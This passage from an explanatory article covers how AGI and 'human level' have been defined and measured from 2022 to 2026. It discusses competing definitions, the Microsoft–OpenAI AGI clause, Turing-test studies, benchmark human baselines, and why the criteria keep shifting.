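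Under this definition, a technology still counts as AI when it works well or has become familiar. A calculator still does arithmetic that somebody would otherwise have to do. But the definition includes nearly every tool for thinking, probably including paper calendars and shopping lists, so a regulator could not use it to decide which products to inspect, and a pollster could not use it to decide which answers to mark correct. Guest is more interested in who does the work and what happens to their skills.

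If the charges against Nate's founder are true, the app appeared to complete purchases while people in the Philippines typed them in. Prosecutors say this was not AI and that calling it AI defrauded investors. Guest's definition, which includes the word "appears", would count it as AI because the technology seemed to do cognitive labour and hid the people who were really doing it. Guest might well accept that, since one of the paper's main claims is that AI often depends on hidden human work. But customers and investors need a word that distinguishes a machine that does the job from people secretly doing it.

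## Human level as a moving target for general AI, 2022 to 2026

Several of the largest AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth and ability. Nearly all definitions of AGI compare machines with people, but they differ on which people the machine has to match, and at what. These differences hardly mattered while machines were far behind everyone, but began to matter after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By September 2026, experts disagreed about whether the same model was AGI.

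### Which people, and at what

Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work almost anywhere "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Hardly anyone noticed the paper. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel for a book about programs that could do more than one narrow task. Goertzel's definition required some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve new problems, but did not mention people. Legg has since described AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive things "that people can typically do".

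OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on jobs rather than mental abilities, and it requires systems to outperform people, not just match them. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, quoted by Information Age, objects that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Automation also affects wages. If software translates for almost nothing, translation makes up less of what the economy pays for, so success at it counts for less under the charter.

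In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below these, "Emerging", is roughly that of an unskilled person, and the proposal placed the chatbots of the time there. The scale rates breadth separately, so AlphaGo was a Virtuoso but a narrow one. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* points out that the proposal didn't specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must perform to count as general.

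Other definitions differ more widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one from 2022 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked for resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Another requires a machine to outperform the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill. The definitions in *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), and Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) borrow from the psychology of human intelligence.

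| Definition | Which people | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | No one in particular | Operations that would otherwise need human intelligence |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work |
| DeepMind levels, 2023 | Skilled adults, by percentile | Most non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities |
| DeepMind framework, 2026 | The median adult with at least a secondary education | Ten cognitive faculties |

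### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues complained that AGI had become "a constantly moving goalpost" and tried to define it precisely. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities based on a century of test results. They adapted tests of ten such abilities for machines and made each ability worth 10% of the total score. A system scoring 100% would count as AGI.

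| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

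GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it could not keep learning from its experience. Developers partly compensate by giving a model a very long text, such as the record of everything it has done so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides the weakness without fixing it. The criticism is reasonable because the method is expensive and breaks down over weeks of work. But people keep diaries for much the same reason and are not considered less capable for doing so.

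A high total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore rescores their results with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so that one very low score pulls down the result. GPT-4 had full marks in four parts of general knowledge and none in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80, but its geometric mean is given as 6.3. Strictly, the geometric mean should be zero, because one of the scores is zero. Replacing that zero with 0.0001 gives 6.3: (100⁴ × 0.0001)^(1/5) ≈ 6.3. A different tiny number would give a different result, so the exact figure means very little, but the paper is right to warn that an ordinary average can hide a serious weakness.

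Many people would not meet these definitions either. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in everything tested, not just anyone with a degree. DeepMind's 2026 framework requires a machine only to match the median adult, but in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of reaching the median in every one would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, so the real share is larger, but most adults would still fall below the median in at least one faculty, and a machine that did the same would not count as AGI.

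*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the psychological approach highly for specifying precisely whom the machine must match. That precision makes it harder to change the standard unnoticed, but doesn't completely fix it, because Hendrycks and colleagues let assessors use the best tests available at the time, and those may get harder.

### AGI as a term in a contract

A great deal of money once depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft could commercialise only OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI. Willison (2026) traces this condition through seven years of announcements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute between the companies. In December 2024 The Information reported that they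 had agreed to define AGI instead as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check this threshold, but it is absurd as a definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from a demanding standard. Microsoft (2025) announced a compromise that October, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Several things depended on the panel or on AGI itself:

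- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's cloud service would remain the only one to offer direct access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 either way. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give them a definition to apply.

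The arrangement lasted six months. Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that these terms end the AGI clause, as does Directions on Microsoft (2026). Because the companies had replaced a definition of AGI with dates and a cap, Microsoft's income was no longer at risk when OpenAI's president said four months later that AGI had probably arrived.

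### A machine passes the imitation game

Meanwhile, a language model had passed the Turing test, the best-known comparison between machines and people. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel, who played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time and had five minutes to tell which was which. The researchers instructed some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

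| Program | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

Interrogators who could not tell the program from the person would pick the program as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so it seemed more human to them than the humans did. No machine can be more human than a human, so the interrogators must have been relying on poor clues. The result also changed with GPT-4.5's instructions, although the model was presumably just as intelligent without the slang. And ELIZA, despite its simple rules, did about as well as GPT-4o. Jones and Bergen treat the game as a measure of how humanlike a program seems, which is only indirectly a measure of intelligence.

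In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Diane Proudfoot, think it is too early to say that any language model has passed. They point out that Turing never limited the length of the game. They let interrogators take as long as they liked, and also ran Turing's man-and-woman version for comparison. In 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo, only one interrogator misidentified the machine. This was a better test, but of an older model, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 would have failed. When Jones and Bergen extended their game to 15 minutes, interrogators still took GPT-5 with a persona for the person 59% of the time. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so nobody knows whether this rate was lower than GPT-4.5's because of the longer game or the different model.

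The public hardly reacted to the result, which "barely made the news" according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The article suggests that someone from the 1990s would have been astonished. Early in 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposed a new "Turing-AGI Test" on the grounds that the original Turing test cannot reliably detect AGI. People had been pointing out the original test's weaknesses since Shannon and McCarthy imagined their look-up table in 1956, so proposing a new one is not necessarily moving the goalposts.

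### Claims that AGI has arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the textbook author Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI already existed, noting that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a lot about the world, and a user can then ask it for almost anything that can be put into words.

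This emphasizes the generality in AGI but drops the comparison with people. A system that attempts everything and does most of it badly would qualify. DeepMind's levels handle this more neatly by classing such a system as "Emerging AGI". Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, raises a different objection in Musser's article: a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet, because it would learn better than we do from much less. His objection concerns how the machine got its abilities, so a higher test score would not answer it.

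In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that current language models have human-level intelligence. They said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either. The philosopher Edward Feser replied that AI does not have human-level intelligence. *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* endorses his reply and calls the four academics' definition of intelligence loose and hazy. Their point about perfection is still a good one against critics who deny that a machine is generally intelligent because it makes some mistakes, but it doesn't answer those who think the machine lacks understanding altogether.

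Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said twice in 2026 that AGI had been reached. In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI might start and run a technology company worth $1 billion. According to Kahn, Huang answered "I think we've achieved AGI", but added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition, and the two statements seem consistent only if he meant something different by AGI the second time.

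OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful, telling reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later decide AGI was created around that time, perhaps with this model. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" that was "sort of" here already. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

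The speakers had money at stake. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked about the same conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want independent evidence.

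The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, tried to provide that evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a test and that no test is generally accepted, so it compares Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests. These include the imitation game, for which it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and Nilsson's 2005 test based on human jobs. A model without a robot body could not attempt some of the others, such as the coffee test often credited to Steve Wozniak, which requires a machine to go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

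Astra did extremely well on some tests, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. OpenAI also announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model found the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it. Not all of OpenAI's achievements are therefore evidence of Astra's abilities.

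The result that attracted the most attention was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things. Earlier models had scored about 1%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation that runs the test reports two scores:

- **62.7% in the standard set-up.** The model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down, and every company's model gets the same treatment.
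- **99.9% with retained reasoning.** The system also keeps the model's hidden working from one request to the next, and condenses long records so that they still fit.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, which is also the fairer way to compare models. The second score seems more appropriate for a comparison with people, because human players keep their train of thought between moves. ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI based on either score. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect result would not prove AGI because, unlike the world, the games have fixed rules and clear endings.

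Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". However, Marcus's first reaction, which gleem quotes in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, described the model, Astra, as apparently a genuine advance. Marcus pointed to ten tasks he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and said he would take success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. One task is to learn almost any new video game quickly, while others require Pulitzer-calibre books and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

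Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Marcus co-authored the Hendrycks definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. His ten tasks set a much higher bar, since some require work at the level of a Pulitzer or a Nobel. But he and Brundage wrote them down in late 2024, well before either Astra or the Hendrycks paper, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. He can instead be faulted for backing two standards that conflict. Forrester had also published its criteria in advance, in August 2025, and concluded that Astra just met the lowest of its four stages of AGI.

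### How a human baseline can mislead

Most of these arguments refer to a *human baseline*, the measured performance of particular people on a task. Measuring human performance is better than guessing it, because people often do worse than expected. In an earlier version of Jones and Bergen's experiment, with one hidden player instead of two, interrogators judged real people to be human in only 66% of games, according to *Who are you?* (2026). GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of games at best. Compared with an assumed human score of 100%, it would have been about 50 percentage points behind instead of 16.

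To build the baseline for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With retained reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up, it reflects the typical successful player, who is presumably better than the typical person.

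ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can", and the number of actions is only one measure of efficiency. Astra used fewer moves than people but much more energy. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing, whereas the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in total. It also estimated that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

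The evaluator METR uses people in a different way, to measure how hard a task is. It has skilled people do the tasks and records how long they take, then finds how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model's *time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls off:

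P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × log₂(*t*/*h*)))

For example, a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a *b* of 0.7 succeeds on 50% of 60-minute tasks, because the logarithm is 0. For a 15-minute task, log₂(15/60) is −2, so the success rate is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. For a four-hour task, it is about 20%. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with an hour's work, or that the model takes an hour to do it.

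In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures depend heavily on whose time METR records. When it introduced the measure in 2025, it found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who already knew it. If people familiar with each task needed only a fifth of the recorded time, a model with a 27-hour horizon would instead have a horizon of about 5.4 hours, with the same successes and failures.

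A fivefold difference matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to hand work to a model instead of an experienced employee, but much less to a forecast. A factor of five is about 2.3 doublings, which takes a little over eight months at the current rate. While progress is this fast, disputes about the baseline are often about whether models reached a milestone this year or last.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it consists of paid freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game design. Judges compare an AI agent's work with what the hired professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and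 Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, Astra was well short of outperforming humans at "most" economically valuable work when Brockman and Huang made their statements.

Human level on this index is below 100%. If two equally good professionals did every project and judges never called a tie, each would win about half the time. With ties, both would score above 50%. Finding a second professional's exact score, and so how far 41.3% is from parity, would require hiring one to do the projects.

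The index also compares one model with many specialists. Clients hired an architect for the building plans and an animator for the cartoon, and hardly anybody could do both jobs well enough to be paid. A single well-educated adult, the standard in the Hendrycks definition, would probably score far below 41.3%. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore below human level if the standard is the right professional for each job, but probably above it if the standard is one well-educated adult.

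| Measure | Who sets the human standard | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public who finished the level | Median number of actions |
| METR's time horizon | Skilled people, often new to the particular task | Time taken |
| Remote Labor Index | The professional hired for each project | Quality of one finished piece of work |

Tools complicate the comparison further. In an additional experiment on ARC-AGI-3, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and other software for each game. The human players had no computer to program and no scratch pad. ARC Prize sensibly treats the experiment as a test of the model and its tools together. Denying a model all tools would also be odd if the aim were to predict how it will perform at work, where people use tools such as spreadsheets.

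### Why the criteria keep changing

The oldest explanation for the shifting criteria is pride, which Turing and Tesler blamed for people's refusal to call machines intelligent. Scientific American's 2025 article attributes the same view to Douglas Hofstadter and suggests that the idea of AGI arose this way, after machines mastered chess and then other separate skills. This explanation has some merit, since Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now use the term AGI really mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul, and neither was part of the original idea.

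The criteria have sometimes moved in the machines' favor, however, which counts against pride as the main cause. Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's 2024 article that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world when robots kept struggling with door knobs and laundry. The definitions came to cover only cognitive tasks, and then only what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which made the standard much easier to meet. Companies with AGI to sell also have a strong incentive to lower the standard, and Musser observes that the leading laboratories have been trying to erase the line between machine and human that the field used to keep redrawing.

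Another explanation is that people discovered the old tests were weak. The best example is the imitation game, at which a program from the 1960s did as well as GPT-4o. Mitchell makes the same criticism of the bar exam and other tests designed for people, because a machine that gets a good mark may not be able to do what a person with that mark can. This criticism is often right, but as with chess, a critic who finds the weakness only after a machine has passed should have some reason for it other than the machine's success. ARC Prize did better by announcing the limits of its test beforehand. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to go on needing many more moves than people.

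ARC Prize deliberately releases harder versions of its tests as AI models improve. It describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which is close to Elaine Rich's definition of AI as whatever people still do better. Machines are therefore bound to fail each new version at first, and it would be unfair to judge AI as a whole by those failures. The approach does have an end point, however. François Chollet, who created the tests, said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

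A third explanation is that "AGI" was always vague, but nobody could see this until machines came close. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared it to a city. A city looks like a single point on a world map, but a driver could truthfully claim to have arrived at the first suburb, the official boundary or the central square, which may be an hour apart. The abilities expected of general AI also came at different times, although in 2005 it was natural to assume that a machine able to hold a conversation could also remember it the next day, learn a new game and hold down a job. In 2025 models were passing for human in conversation, but the best agent could do only 2.5% of the freelance projects and GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories.

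The vagueness of the term explains the disputes of 2026 better than pride does. Agüera y Arcas, Forrester and Marcus all stated their definitions, and each reached the answer that follows from their own. They disagree mainly about the definition and much less about what Astra can do. Vagueness can't explain everyone's behaviour, because it also lets people choose whichever meaning suits them. Huang took advantage of this when he used the term for two different things within six months.

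Some researchers go further and say that "human level" was never a coherent standard. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different abilities can conflict. Young children learn quickly because their minds are still changing, which also makes them poor at long-term planning. So there is no single human level for a machine to reach, even within one person's lifetime. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan adds that schooling changes what people can do, since many teenagers now pass calculus courses that were beyond almost everyone a few centuries ago. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

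Gopnik is right that no single number can rank a child, an adult and a chatbot, but specific comparisons with people can still be clear. "Needs fewer moves than the median member of the public who finished the level" and "does work at least as good as the hired animator's" are both clear. Such comparisons become vague only when someone adds them up and calls the total human level. Even the total would be clear if a machine did everything better than everybody, because the choice of people would no longer matter. Until then, anyone who says that a machine has or has not reached human level still has to say which humans they mean, as Johnson asked about Astra.
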